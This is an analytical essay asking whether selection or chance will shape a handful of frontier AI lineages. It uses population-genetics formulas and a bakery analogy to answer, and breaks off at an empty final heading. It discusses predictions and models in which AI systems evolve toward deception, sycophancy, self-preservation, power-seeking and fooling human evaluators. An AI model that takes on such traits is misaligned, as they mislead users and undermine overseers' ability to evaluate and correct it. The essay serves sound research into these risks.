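# Selection and chance in frontier AI lineages: effective population size and generation counts

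## The question: can selection shape a few AI lineages over a dozen generations?

In natural selection, traits become more common because the things that carry them leave more successors. Biologists developed the theory for living organisms, but it doesn't depend on genes, and since 2023 researchers have applied it to AI. Some of them expect competition to spread deception, self-preservation and flattery among AI systems, even where no developer wants those traits.

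Luck also changes which traits are common in a population, because some members leave more successors than others for reasons unrelated to their traits. Biologists call this drift. Selection reliably outweighs drift only in populations that are large enough, and it needs many generations to change a trait much. The leading AI models come from a few developers, each of which builds its next model on its last, and there may be only a dozen or so such steps in a decade. If so, evolutionary theory may be of little use in predicting what those models will be like in ten years.

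### Selection and luck in a town of bakeries

Bakers raise sourdough bread with a starter, a live culture of yeast and bacteria. A new bakery often gets its starter from an older one. Suppose a town has five bakeries, and every so often five new ones replace them, each taking its starter from one of the old five. A line of starters, each descended from the one before, is a lineage, and each round of replacement is a generation. A starter's fitness is the number of new bakeries it supplies on average.

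One of the five starters makes dough rise faster. New bakers slightly prefer it, so it supplies 1.1 bakeries for every 1 that a rival starter supplies. Biologists express this advantage as a selection coefficient, here s = 0.1. If the starter spreads because it is faster, that is selection. Drift is any change in how common each starter is that comes from accidents, such as one baker falling ill before passing a starter on while another happens to have three apprentices.

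Selection alone would raise the quick starter's share of the town from 20% to 21.6% in one generation. Luck in the bakers' choices makes the actual share vary around that figure with a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. There is a 30% chance that nobody picks the quick starter and it disappears at once, only slightly below the 33% chance it would have with no advantage.

In a town of 5,000 bakeries, 1,000 of which use the quick starter, selection still raises the starter's share by 1.6 points, but luck scatters the result by only about 0.6 of a point. The share climbs steadily from 20% to about 44% after a dozen generations.

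If every bakery ends up with the quick starter, the trait has reached fixation. If the quick starter also happens to taste sour, sourness will spread too, though nobody chose it, which biologists call hitchhiking. The effective population size, or Ne, is the size of an idealised population that would drift as fast as the real one. If a town's fifty bakeries all took their starters from the same three, its Ne is much smaller than fifty. As a rule of thumb, selection outweighs drift once the advantage s exceeds roughly one over Ne.

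A frontier AI lineage is a line of leading models, each built from its predecessor's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), data, code or methods. One developer usually owns the whole line. A generation is one step from parent model to successor, and fitness is the expected number, or share, of successors that a model or lineage leaves. Counting is harder than with bakeries because, although Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, hosted more than three million of them by 2026 (Gilestro, 2026, *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*), most descend from a few foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt.

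### Hendrycks's argument

Much of the later work on AI and evolution responds to a 2023 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks starts from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection in any domain. These are variation (individuals differ), retention (later individuals resemble the earlier ones they come from) and differential fitness (different variants spread at different rates). *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, restates the conditions and notes that various technologies meet them.

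The conditions rest on the Price equation, which Harris (2026) derives in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. The change in a trait's average value over one generation equals the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, plus the average change in the trait from parent to offspring, with each parent weighted by its fitness. The equation has no term for DNA, which is why Hendrycks thinks the theory also applies to machines.

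Hendrycks expects AI to meet the condition of variation, with many agents rather than a single dominant one, because a company, an army and a private user want different things from them. Retention doesn't require literal reproduction. Developers copy and modify models and imitate their rivals' models, and even when they train a model from scratch they reuse architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. Differential fitness arises because people copy and adopt the more accurate, efficient and adaptable systems more often. In *Darwin's LLMs*, the blogger bturtel finds all three conditions in current language models, whose downloads on Hugging Face range from none to millions.

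Meeting the conditions shows only that selection can occur. Hendrycks needs two further claims to conclude that it is dangerous. He holds that selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads a system's own information at others' expense, with or without intent. He also holds that selection may come to dominate AI development, because competing companies and militaries will relax safety measures that slow them down. Other developers would then overtake one that built an unselfish system.

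Hendrycks predicts traits by asking what would get a system kept and copied. Being useful helps, but so does seeming useful. He expects sycophancy because people reward answers they believe to be right, so a system does well by confirming what they already believe. Self-preservation also helps, since a system built into a firm's daily operations will survive more often than one that is easy to switch off. He adds power-seeking, deception, the ability of a system to copy itself onto other computers, and weak moral constraints. Weak constraints help because an agent whose only rule is to avoid getting caught has more options than one that never breaks the law. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, sum up the prediction as instinctive drives for self-preservation, dominance and resource accumulation.

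Hendrycks thinks the outcome can be changed, and he proposes carefully designing agents' motivations, limiting their actions, and building institutions that encourage cooperation. He also states that the number of generations matters rather than the number of years, and he expects AI generations to become so short that millions could pass within a human lifetime.

One of his examples shows how much the number of lineages can matter. He describes web browsers as an evolving population in which Chrome displaced Internet Explorer. Very few lineages competed, and Internet Explorer held its position for a time partly because some websites required it, which had little to do with its quality as a browser. It eventually lost because it had become slow, insecure and incompatible with much of the web. Disadvantages that large can decide a contest even among a few competitors. For selection to favor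 the predicted traits among a few AI lineages, those traits would need effects of similar size.

### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen replied in April 2023 in the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*. He called Hendrycks a serious person but said he did not understand why Hendrycks saw so much force in the paper, which is a series of verbal arguments. Cowen noted that evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models, and asked why Hendrycks had not built one before announcing a probability of doom above 80%.

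He wanted it to include two points. The first is that people, at least early on, will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. The second is that people can apply principal-agent contracts, which employers use to reward workers whose effort is hard to observe, to AI systems. If AI systems are risk-neutral, these contracts might work as well as any arrangement could. If they are risk-averse, they will shirk somewhat, and if they shirk altogether, people will stop investing in them, which is a form of selection.

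Hendrycks has an answer to the point about pleasing people, because his sycophantic system pleases them too. The two men disagree about how often pleasing users differs from serving them, and a model would have to include that as an assumption. Cowen's additions concern the direction of selection, and he did not ask how strong it would be or how many lineages it would act on.

Three years later Harris built a formal model close to what Cowen had asked for. In it, AI systems design their own successors, and humans set fitness by deciding how much computing power each successor gets. Because a lineage never returns to an earlier program, the possible programs form an infinite tree. Fitness need not rise, but it converges on the highest reachable value if it is bounded and every system has at least some fixed probability of producing a "locked" copy of itself. Harris also shows that if fooling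 human evaluators adds to a system's fitness on top of genuine capability, evolution selects for both.

That supports Hendrycks's claim about deception, given enough time. But the theorems describe what happens as the number of generations grows without limit, and the model tracks population shares, with each lineage growing by a fixed multiplier. In the model, a lineage can shrink, but it cannot die out by chance in its first generation.

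### The small-numbers argument

The town of five bakeries meets all of Lewontin's conditions, yet its better starter still has a 30% chance of vanishing in the first generation. The conditions set no minimum population size or number of generations. The Price equation doesn't make the prediction reliable either. If we calculate it from the number of successors each parent actually left, rather than the expected number, a baker who gets three apprentices by luck produces a covariance just as a good starter does.

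Applied to AI, this becomes an argument with five premises.

1. What competition sorts is frontier lineages.
2. Effectively there are about five of them.
3. They pass through about a dozen generations in a decade.
4. The advantage that a trait gives its lineage in each generation is near or below one over the effective number of lineages.
5. No stronger selection acts elsewhere, for example among the candidate models inside a laboratory.

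Therefore selection predicts little about the traits of frontier models over the next decade.

With five lineages, the fourth premise sets the threshold at s = 0.2. A deceptive lineage would have to leave about 1.2 successors for every 1 that an honest rival leaves before we could expect deception to win through selection rather than chance. The small number of generations is a separate limit. Even in the town of 5,000 bakeries, where luck hardly mattered, the quick starter did not reach half the bread in a dozen rounds.

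The fifth premise looks the easiest to attack. If a laboratory trains a hundred candidate versions of a model and releases the one its testers like best, flattery could increase greatly within that company's models even if no rival fails. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models this process, with a developer generating a number of variants in each generation, evaluating them and keeping the better ones. It finds that there is an optimal number of variants.

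Even if all five premises hold, harmful traits could still spread. Drift can carry a harmful trait to fixation as well as a harmless one, and among five lineages it can do so quickly. Developers may also put a trait into their models on purpose, or all adopt a training method that produces it by accident. The argument is only against the inference that a trait will spread by the 2030s because it helps a lineage compete. The following sections derive the one-over-Ne rule and then test the premises in turn. The figures of five lineages and a dozen generations are estimates that need defending.

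### Who has come closest

No published work appears to make the whole argument, but several parts of it have been published. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) directly supports the first premise. It treats whole trained models and their lineages as the evolving entities and compares training a single model to an organism's development.

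Gilestro's work on drift comes closest to the small-numbers argument, but it covers drift within one lineage rather than among a few competing lineages. He shows that, in a minimal setting, a model retrained on its parent's output exactly follows the Wright–Fisher process, the standard model of drift in population genetics. Such a line of models loses rare knowledge the way small villages lose rare surnames. The "individuals" in his population are the training samples passed from parent to child, which number in the hundreds in his simulations and could be far more numerous in practice.

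The populations in Eicher (2026), *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, are closer to that picture. Eicher simulated models that carry sets of beliefs and reproduce according to their scores on an alignment test. A deceptive belief scores well on the test, but its real effect is harmful. In simulations without mutation, Eicher attributes change mainly to drift and finds that starting conditions strongly determine the outcome. In the simplest version, increasing the selection pressure barely changed the final share of deceptive beliefs, which stayed between 19% and 21%.

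Selection still had an effect in these simulations. When a tenth of the starting beliefs were deceptive, that share rose to about 32%, because deceptive beliefs scored as highly on the test, on average, as benign ones, and both displaced neutral beliefs. Once Eicher added mutation, stronger selection raised test scores markedly. Developers change their models a great deal between generations, so the simulations with mutation are probably more realistic. The experiments vary selection pressure, mutation and test quality, but they don't show how many lineages would be needed for these results to hold at the frontier.

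Chance also decides the outcome in another recent model. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI lineages whose members can all fail together, because they share weights and infrastructure, and which humans may then restore. In one set of 1,000 simulations that differed only in the timing of these failures, humans came out ahead within ten human generations in 52% of runs. The randomness comes from the shared failures, not from the small number of lineages.

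In most of their results, Lo and Zhao assume that AI behaviour adjusts immediately to selection, but they acknowledge that real adjustment takes time, especially when the favoured type is rare or its advantage is small. In their example, helping humans lowers an AI lineage's growth by 5% in every generation and brings it no benefit. The ratio of helpful to selfish AIs falls to about 8% of its starting value over 50 AI generations, while the same calculation gives 54% after twelve.

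## When selection beats chance: the one-over-Ne rule

The one-over-Ne threshold comes from a model that Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright, two founders of population genetics, had worked out by the early 1930s. They developed it for organisms, but it assumes only a fixed number of members and a rule for choosing parents, so it also applies to the town of bakeries.

### Replacing a whole generation at once

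The Wright–Fisher model replaces all N members of a population at once. Each new member copies the type of one parent, drawn independently from the old generation. Any given carrier of the favoured variant is 1 + s times as likely to be drawn as any given member without it. This is the haploid version of the model, in which each organism has one copy of each gene.

Suppose a share p of the population carries the variant. Each carrier counts for 1 + s and everyone else for 1, so a newcomer picks a carrier with probability p(1 + s)/(1 + sp). With p = 0.2 and s = 0.1 this gives 0.2157, the 21.6% of the five-bakery town. For small s, selection changes the share in one generation by very nearly

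s·p(1 − p).

The factor p(1 − p) appears because selection can change a variant's frequency only when the population contains both types. It is largest when the population is evenly split and approaches zero when almost everyone or almost no one has the variant.

Chance enters through the picks themselves. They are N independent draws, like N tosses of a weighted coin, so the new share scatters around its expected value with a variance of about

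p(1 − p)/N.

Both expressions contain p(1 − p). Divide it out, and s is left on one side and 1/N on the other.

This short derivation of the rule looks suspicious because it compares an average with a variance. The typical size of a random fluctuation is the square root of the variance, which is much larger than the variance. Suppose a town has 5,000 bakeries, half of them with the quick starter, and the starter's advantage is only s = 0.001, five times the threshold of 0.0002. In one generation, selection adds 0.025 percentage points to the starter's share, while luck typically moves it 0.7 points up or down, which would hide the effect of selection.

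Selection pushes the same way in every generation, so its effect grows in proportion to the number of generations. Accidents partly cancel, so their combined effect grows only with the square root of that number. In this town the two effects are equal after about 800 generations, and selection has the larger effect from then on. Drift alone would need about N generations, here 5,000, to put one type of starter in every bakery, so selection has time to catch up. With s = 0.00002, a tenth of the threshold, selection would need two million generations to catch up, and drift would have put one type in every bakery long before then. The threshold is roughly the advantage at which selection catches up just as drift would be finishing. These calculations hold p near one half throughout, so they give the threshold only to within a factor of two or so.

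Individuals in real populations seldom have as equal a chance of becoming parents as they do in the model, so Ne takes the place of N. Biologists usually infer Ne indirectly, but in 1956 Peter Buri measured drift generation by generation, following a neutral gene variant through more than a hundred populations of fruit flies. The populations had 16 flies each but drifted as fast as idealised populations of 11.5.

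### The probability of taking over

A variant that nobody reintroduces must eventually spread to everyone (fixation) or disappear. Kimura (1962) begins *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population* by observing that a mutant's fate depends on chance as well as selection, and credits Fisher (1922) with the first quantitative treatment. Kimura's own contribution was a general formula for the probability of fixation.

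The derivation is short. Let u(p) be the probability that a variant now at share p ends up everywhere. That probability must equal the average of u over all the shares the variant might have in the next generation, since one of them is where it will continue from. If the share moves only a little in each generation, this condition becomes

M·u′ + (V/2)·u″ = 0,

where M is the average change in the share, V is its variance, and u′ and u″ are the first and second derivatives of u. Put in M = s·p(1 − p) and V = p(1 − p)/Ne, and p(1 − p) cancels again, leaving u″ = −2Ne·s·u′. So the slope of u falls exponentially as p rises. A variant that nobody carries cannot take over and one that everybody carries already has, so u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, and the solution is

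u(p) = (1 − e^(−2Ne·s·p)) / (1 − e^(−2Ne·s)).

As s approaches zero, u(p) approaches p, so a neutral variant takes over with a probability equal to its current share. When s is not zero, u(p) depends on s and Ne only through their product. By this formula, a variant with s = 0.1 in a population of 100 is as likely to take over as one with s = 0.001 in a population of 10,000, if both start from the same share.

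For a population that starts evenly split, the formula simplifies to 1/(1 + e^(−Ne·s)). A variant with no advantage wins half the time. At the threshold, s = 1/Ne, a variant wins 73% of the time, compared with 52% at a tenth of the threshold, 88% at twice the threshold and 98% at four times. The probability rises smoothly, with no abrupt change at the threshold. In *Formal properties of the probability of fixation*, McCandlish, Epstein and Plotkin (2013) compare cutoffs that other biologists have proposed for calling a mutation nearly neutral. One requires the product of population size and advantage to be far below 2, and another allows anything below 4. They conclude that any specific cutoff is arbitrary.

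This is partly why textbooks variously give the threshold as 1/Ne, 1/(2Ne) or 1/(4Ne). Some authors compare s with the drift variance, as above, while others find where the exponent in Kimura's formula equals one, which halves the threshold. Another reason is that animals and most plants are diploid, so they carry two copies of each gene. A population of N diploid organisms holds 2N copies, so drift is half as strong for the same number of organisms and both thresholds halve again. *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance* handles this by writing the exponent as 2c·Ne·s, with c = 1 for haploids. Authors also differ on whether s means the advantage of carrying one copy or two, which changes the threshold by another factor of two.

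A model built from one predecessor resembles a haploid organism, so the threshold at which selection beats chance in AI lineages is either 1/Ne or 1/(2Ne). With five lineages, that is 0.2 or 0.1. The difference would matter only if we knew a trait's effect on a lineage's success to within a factor of two.

### Five bakeries, replaced one at a time

Kimura's formula is an approximation, and it is poorly suited to a population of five. *Bridging Wright-Fisher and Moran models* (Alexandre, Abbara and colleagues, 2024) derives it for a large population and an advantage of about the same size as 1/N. With only five bakeries, one bakery's choice of starter shifts the share by 20 points, so the share no longer moves in small steps.

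An exact answer exists for a slightly different model, named after the Australian statistician Patrick Moran. Moran (1959) studied whether a single mutant survives in a haploid population whose generations overlap. In a Moran town, one random bakery closes at each step, rather than all of them together, and a new one opens with a starter from an existing bakery, chosen with the usual preference for the quick starter. *Biological applications of the theory of birth-and-death processes* points out that many results that are only approximate in the Wright–Fisher model can be derived exactly in this one.

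Many steps change nothing, because a new bakery often has the same type of starter as the one it replaced. When the number of quick starters does change, the odds that it rises rather than falls are always r to 1, where r = 1 + s, however many there are. The contest is therefore the same as that of a gambler with a slight edge who bets one chip at a time until they have either all N chips or none. Each additional chip raises the gambler's chance of winning everything by 1/r times as much as the chip before it. With five chips, the gains form the series 1, 1/r, 1/r², 1/r³, 1/r⁴, scaled so that they add up to one. The first chip's share of that total is the probability that a single carrier takes over, and for any N it equals

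(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N).

A quick starter in one of five bakeries has a 0.20 chance of spreading to all five if it has no advantage. The chance rises to 0.24 with an advantage of s = 0.1, to 0.38 with s = 0.5, and to 0.52 with s = 1. At s = 1, new bakers prefer the starter two to one over any rival. That is an enormous advantage by the standards of biology, but the starter still loses almost half the time.

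A quick starter used by one of 1,000 bakeries has a 0.001 chance of taking over if it has no advantage, and s = 0.1 raises that to 0.091. Selection therefore multiplies its chance by 91 in the large town, compared with 1.2 in the small one. The starter still fails more than nine times in ten in the large town, although its advantage is a hundred times 1/N. Nearly all those failures happen early, while only a handful of bakeries use it. The comparison is fairer if the starter begins with a 20% share in both towns. It is then practically certain to win in the large town, where 200 bakeries have it, and wins 24% of the time in the small town, where one of the five does.

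McCandlish and colleagues split a variant's chance of taking over into a part that comes from selection and a part that comes from the population being small. The selection part is 1 − 1/r, the chance the variant would approach as the population grows without limit. The other part is nearly the chance that an equally harmful variant would take over. For the quick starter among five, with s = 0.1, selection contributes 9 percentage points and the town's small size contributes 15. At s = 1, selection contributes 50 of the 52 points.

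Kimura's formula with Ne = 5 gives higher values than the Moran model. The table compares them with exact solutions of both models for one carrier among five.

| Advantage of the single carrier | s = 0 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moran model, N = 5, exact | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Kimura's formula, Ne = 2.5 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Wright–Fisher model, N = 5, exact | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
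| Kimura's formula, Ne = 5 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

Most of the gap between the top and bottom rows comes from using the wrong Ne. In a Moran town, one bakery may close the week after it opens while another lasts for years and supplies half its neighbours, so luck in how long a bakery survives adds to luck in how often new bakers pick it. Alexandre and colleagues show that over one generation drift is twice as strong in the Moran model as in the Wright–Fisher model, while selection is equally strong, so a Moran population of N has an Ne of about N/2. With Ne = 2.5, Kimura's formula matches the exact Moran value at s = 0.1.

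The remaining error at s = 0.5 and s = 1 comes from the approximation itself, which overstates the effect of a large advantage in a tiny population. McCandlish and colleagues cite a proof that Kimura's formula always overstates a favoured variant's chance of fixation in the haploid Wright–Fisher model, as it does in the last two rows.

AI developers do not replace their models on the same day, so the Wright–Fisher model somewhat overstates the strength of selection among their lineages. Alexandre and colleagues built a model that covers the cases between Wright–Fisher and Moran by replacing a fraction ρ of the population at each step. They obtain Ne = N/(2 − ρ), and most values of ρ put Ne closer to the Moran value. On release timing alone, five lineages would drift like an idealised population of between two and a half and five. With an Ne of two and a half, the threshold for s is 0.4, and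 a single carrier with that advantage has an exact Moran fixation probability of 0.35.

### How fast variety disappears

Drift also removes variety when no variant has any advantage. Pick two bakeries in a Wright–Fisher town. The chance that both took their starter from the same parent is 1/N, and if they did, their starters are identical. Otherwise they are as likely to differ as two bakeries of the previous generation were. So the probability that two members differ shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/N in each generation, and after t generations of drift alone it has fallen to

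(1 − 1/Ne)^t

of its initial value.

If five bakeries start with five different starters, two bakeries chosen twelve generations later have a 7% chance of still using different ones. In a town of 5,000 bakeries that all start with different starters, that chance falls by only about a quarter of one percent over the same period. The formula leaves out new variants that bakers may create, which would keep some variety in the town.

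Alexandre and colleagues trace the loss of variety backwards by giving the average time since all members of a population last shared an ancestor. This is about 2(N − 1) generations for large Wright–Fisher populations and about half that in the Moran model. They found that the estimate remains good for moderate N. Extended to a population of only five, it suggests that all the starters in town descend from one that existed about eight generations ago, or only four or five if bakeries close one at a time, as in the Moran model.

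If every bakery in a small town uses the same sour starter, that is weak evidence that bakers or customers like sour bread, because one starter or another would probably have taken over anyway. The same caution applies to a trait that all the surviving AI lineages inherited from one early model. It does not apply if several developers arrived at the trait independently, because drift explains the loss of alternatives but does not explain why the same trait would appear repeatedly.

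### What small populations fail to remove

The rule also covers harmful variants, which is where it has most influenced biology. In the 1970s the geneticist Tomoko Ohta developed what became the nearly neutral theory. Kimura had proposed that most genetic differences that accumulate between species have no effect on fitness, but Ohta argued that many are slightly harmful. Selection removes such mutations from a large population, where their disadvantage exceeds the threshold. In a small population the threshold is higher, so the same mutations fall below it, and some drift to fixation almost as if they were neutral.

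Ohta's theory therefore predicts that small populations accumulate slightly harmful changes faster than large ones. In a version of the model where all mutations are harmful to varying degrees, she found numerically that the rate of accumulation is inversely proportional to population size. McCandlish and colleagues later derived the same relation from a formula.

In the Moran town, a starter that is slower than its rivals by a factor of 1.1 and begins in one of five bakeries has a 16% chance of taking over, compared with 20% for a neutral starter. In the town of a thousand, the slower starter practically never takes over.

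The biologist Michael Lynch concluded that chance limits how far selection can refine a trait, a limit known as the drift barrier. Each improvement in a trait, such as the accuracy with which cells copy DNA, tends to bring a smaller benefit than the one before. Once the benefit of the next improvement falls below about one over Ne, small improvements and small deteriorations spread almost equally often, and refinement stalls. Larger populations should therefore copy DNA more accurately.

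Measured mutation rates fit this. The bacterium *E. coli*, with an effective population size of around a hundred million, makes roughly two errors per ten billion DNA letters in each generation. Humans, whose long-run effective population size is only about ten thousand, make roughly one per hundred million, about fifty times as many. The comparison is imperfect because dozens or hundreds of cell divisions separate a human parent from a child, while a bacterium divides once per generation. Lynch answers that selection acts on the errors that offspring inherit, so errors should be counted per generation.

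Under the nearly neutral theory, if competition among five AI lineages is too noisy to spread a slightly advantageous kind of deception, it is also too noisy to remove a slightly disadvantageous kind. This weakens both the fear that the market will reward a mildly dishonest model and the hope that it will punish one, because both would require a market response of about the same strength.

### Fate, speed and odds

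The formulas for fixation give the probability that a variant eventually takes over, but not how long that takes. This can be a very long time in a large population, as the quick starter's slow spread among 5,000 bakeries showed.

Selection still has some effect below the threshold. McCandlish and colleagues start their analysis from an identity for the Moran model: the chance that a helpful variant takes over, divided by the chance that an equally harmful one does, is r^(N − 1). With r = 1.1, this ratio is 1.46 for five bakeries, corresponding to the 24% and 16% above, and has 42 digits for a thousand bakeries.

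A ratio of 1.46 is little help in predicting what will happen to one trait in one town. Its effect would be clear across a hundred separate towns, where about 24 would adopt the helpful starter and about 16 the harmful one. The same reasoning could support Hendrycks's prediction about a whole family of traits if those traits spread independently. When many traits each have a slight advantage, more of them should spread than chance alone would allow, even if nobody can say which. But the traits of an AI model are not independent. Deception, flattery and self-preservation are passed on together in whichever lineage has them, so five lineages provide something closer to one independent trial than to a hundred.

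### What counts as chance

The split between selection and luck relies on an imaginary population that grows without limit. Biologists often express this by saying that drift is absent in an infinite population. Abrams (2024), in *Infinite Population Models and Random Drift*, argues that this makes no sense if taken literally. Evolution is change in relative frequencies, but if infinitely many organisms carry a trait and infinitely many don't, the share of carriers is infinity divided by infinity, which is undefined.

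The philosophers Elliott Sober and Michael Strevens read statements about infinite populations more charitably, as shorthand for a limit: the probability that drift has any noticeable effect falls toward zero as N increases. Abrams thinks this fits some models but not all of them. He describes a textbook simulation by the geneticist John Gillespie that sets the population at 5,000 but contains no drift. The program uses the number only to set how close to 100% the variant must get before the run stops. Abrams concludes that biologists use "infinite population" as a figure of speech to indicate that they have left out certain effects of drift.

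On that account, leaving drift out of a model is a choice that needs a justification, usually that the population is large. Harris's model leaves drift out, which is reasonable if very many programs compete and doubtful if only five do.

Abrams deliberately leaves open what drift is and assumes only that it involves random effects. In the bakery example, the baker who fell ill before passing on a starter did so for ordinary medical reasons. The illness still counts as chance because it had nothing to do with how fast the starter works. Chance in this sense is a cause of success or failure that is unrelated to the trait in question.

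The same event can therefore be drift for one trait and selection for another. Suppose one developer's lineage pulls ahead because the company secured a large supply of chips. If the company's access to chips had nothing to do with how much its models flatter users, the lineage's success is luck with respect to flattery, and any flattery that spreads with it has hitchhiked. But the company may have secured the chips because its models impressed investors, in which case selection favoured the ability to impress investors. If the models impressed investors by flattering them, selection favoured flattery too.

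The selection coefficient is also hard to estimate for frontier AI lineages. It describes expected numbers of successors, and a biologist can estimate it by watching many carriers and many rivals, as Buri watched more than a hundred populations. The AI lineages have a single history that nobody can rerun to see how often the more deceptive developer would have come out ahead. Researchers have to judge whether deception helped by studying the causes of each success, for instance by finding out why customers chose one model over another.

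## What counts as an individual when AI models are the population

The one-over-Ne threshold depends on a count of individuals, and what counts as an individual depends on the question. If the question is which strain of yeast will take over a jar of sourdough starter, the individuals are cells. There are billions of them, so a well-established strain that grows slightly faster will almost certainly win. Luck matters a great deal in which starter takes over a town, because the individuals are then the town's five bakeries.

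The small-numbers argument depends on counting frontier lineages as the individuals. The individuals could instead be words in training text, the samples a model learns from, candidate models inside a laboratory, released models, developers, or running copies of a single model. Some of these populations have a handful of members and others have millions, so the choice can make a millionfold difference to the threshold at which selection outweighs chance.

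A candidate also has to meet Lewontin's three conditions for the trait in question. If every individual is equally deceptive, for example, selection among them cannot make deception more common.

### Words in a corpus

People now publish text that language models wrote, and later models learn from it. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) studies this loop with n-gram models, which predict the next word by counting what followed the last few words in a corpus (body of text). In each generation, a model learns from a corpus of M tokens (here, words) and writes new text to replace a fraction α of it. The next model learns from the result. The individuals are the M positions in the corpus, and the word in each position corresponds to the type of starter in each bakery.

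In the simplest version the model ignores context and picks words according to how common they are. If it replaces the whole corpus, this is exactly the Wright–Fisher process, because each new position copies the word at a random old position. For partial replacement, Riis obtains

Ne = M / [2α(2 − α)].

The 2 at the front comes from the convention for diploid organisms. If we write the drift variance as p(1 − p)/Ne, as for the bakeries, the formula becomes M/[α(2 − α)], and a fully replaced corpus has an Ne of M. Replacing a tenth of the corpus at a time makes drift about five times weaker per step, but it takes ten steps to produce as much new text as one full replacement. Measured per M new tokens, Ne is M/(2 − α), as Alexandre and colleagues found for populations between the Wright–Fisher and Moran models.

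One of Riis's corpora is Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, about four million words. A corpus of that size has a selection threshold of about one in four million, so a publishing rule that favoured a common phrase by one in 100,000 would eventually outweigh drift.

Drift still changed this corpus a great deal in a dozen generations. Riis ran the loop twelve times with a model that predicts each word from the two before it, replacing the whole text each time. About 47% of Doyle's vocabulary survived, as did 45% of Jane Austen's and 41% of Charles Darwin's. When the model replaced only a quarter of the text each time, 82% to 86% of each vocabulary survived.

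The losses are heavy because most of the distinct words in a book are rare. A word that occurs once has a 37% chance of vanishing in one full replacement, however long the corpus is. In the simplest version of the model, the chance that it has vanished after twelve replacements is 86%. A large population protects variants that are already common, but it does little for a variant with a single carrier, which is why the quick starter often failed in the town of 1,000 bakeries.

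Riis adds selection through rules about what gets published. If people publish whatever the models write, the corpus settles into text that a model with a short memory could have produced. If the rules reward quality or correctness, richer structure persists. By the same logic, a rule that rewarded flattering text would keep flattery in the corpus, even if no developer gained on another. Riis uses n-gram models because he can solve them exactly, and he doesn't claim that modern language models literally behave like them.

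### Samples in a training set

Developers now often train models on text that earlier models wrote, so the child model receives only a finite set of samples of what its parent could have written. In Gilestro's framework, these samples are the individuals. He treats a model's knowledge as a list of items, each representing a fact, a capability or a way of behaving, and each with some probability of appearing in the model's output. To make a child, he draws n samples from the parent, adds m samples of verified real data, and sets the child's probabilities to the items' frequencies in the pool.

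Gilestro measures diversity as the probability that two randomly drawn items differ. Without real data, this probability is multiplied by 1 − 1/n in each generation, which is the bakery formula with n in place of Ne. With n = 200, as in his main simulations, a line of models keeps 94% of its diversity after a dozen generations, while five bakeries keep 7%.

Real data work like immigrants who bring lost variants back. Drift removes a share 1/n of the diversity in each generation. When real samples are a small minority, a pair drawn from the pool includes at least one of them with a probability of about 2m/n, and such a pair is as diverse as the real data themselves. Both quantities are proportional to 1/n, so n cancels when they balance. Diversity then settles at about

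2m/(2m + 1)

of its level in the real data. One real sample per generation keeps two thirds of the diversity, and ten keep 95%, whether the child learns from two hundred other samples or two million. The number of real samples matters and their share does not. Conservation biologists have a similar rule, that one migrant per generation is enough to keep a small population connected to a larger one.

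These figures describe overall diversity, which consists mostly of common items. Keeping a particular rare item takes far more real samples. If it appears in one real sample in ten thousand, a developer must add about ten thousand real samples in every generation for even a 63% chance of including it at least once. Gilestro connects this to an experiment by other researchers in which about 250 documents were enough to teach a rare behaviour to models of very different sizes, although the largest was trained on twenty times as much text as the smallest.

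He then tested how far trained neural networks depart from the model. Two networks that generate sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost diversity more slowly than drift predicts but retained spurious items. An image-generating network instead concentrated on its most common outputs. He trained it on thirty kinds of handwritten digit, then trained each new copy only on the previous copy's digits. Within fifteen generations, the copies drew only one kind. Adding about 10% real digits in each generation preserved all thirty, whereas the simple model needed about 5% real data to keep 95% of its diversity.

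Gilestro treats these departures as a measurable bias on top of drift. The bias belongs to the second term of the Price equation, the average change from parent to offspring. Because it pushes in the same direction every generation, it can change a line of models more than drift does, even without selection.

All n samples come from one parent and go into one child, so n measures how faithfully a lineage copies itself. None of this gives an Ne for competition between companies, which would measure how reliably a better lineage displaces a worse one.

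Selection can act among the samples, though, if a developer trains the next model only on outputs that score well. This selection can be very precise, because there may be millions of samples, but it favours whatever the score measures. In one of Gilestro's simulations, sixty agents evolved for eighty generations while he scored them only on how much they agreed with one another, and they converged on a wrong answer. He notes that they had to converge, because the scoring rewarded agreement.

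### Training is closer to development than to selection

Ordinary training shapes a model's traits more than anything else does, and people often describe it as selection. A training run adjusts the model's weights in many small steps, each of which reduces its errors or raises its score. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Giulio Dalla Riva calls this developmental optimisation and distinguishes it from selection among whole models, which developers copy, modify, keep or abandon.

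The Price equation supports this distinction. At each step of a training run, one set of weights has one successor. With only one parent, fitness cannot vary, so the covariance term is zero and the second term, transmission, accounts for all of the change. A company can therefore train a model to flatter its users without any rival losing ground, and the number of lineages does not limit how far that training can go.

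Reinforcement learning can come close to selection with answers, rather than models, as the individuals. A developer often has the model produce several different answers to the same question, adjusts the weights to make the higher-scoring ones more likely, and repeats this many thousands of times. With so many answers, even a slight scoring advantage for flattering ones will have an effect if it is consistent.

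If we accept that description, selection for flattery is strong and fast, and the small-numbers argument does not apply to it. But this differs from Hendrycks's claim that companies with deceptive or selfish systems will outcompete companies without them. The raters and scoring rules determine which answers succeed, and a developer can change them. Competition between companies might still influence the choice of scoring rule, but only through a few developers.

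### Whole models as individuals

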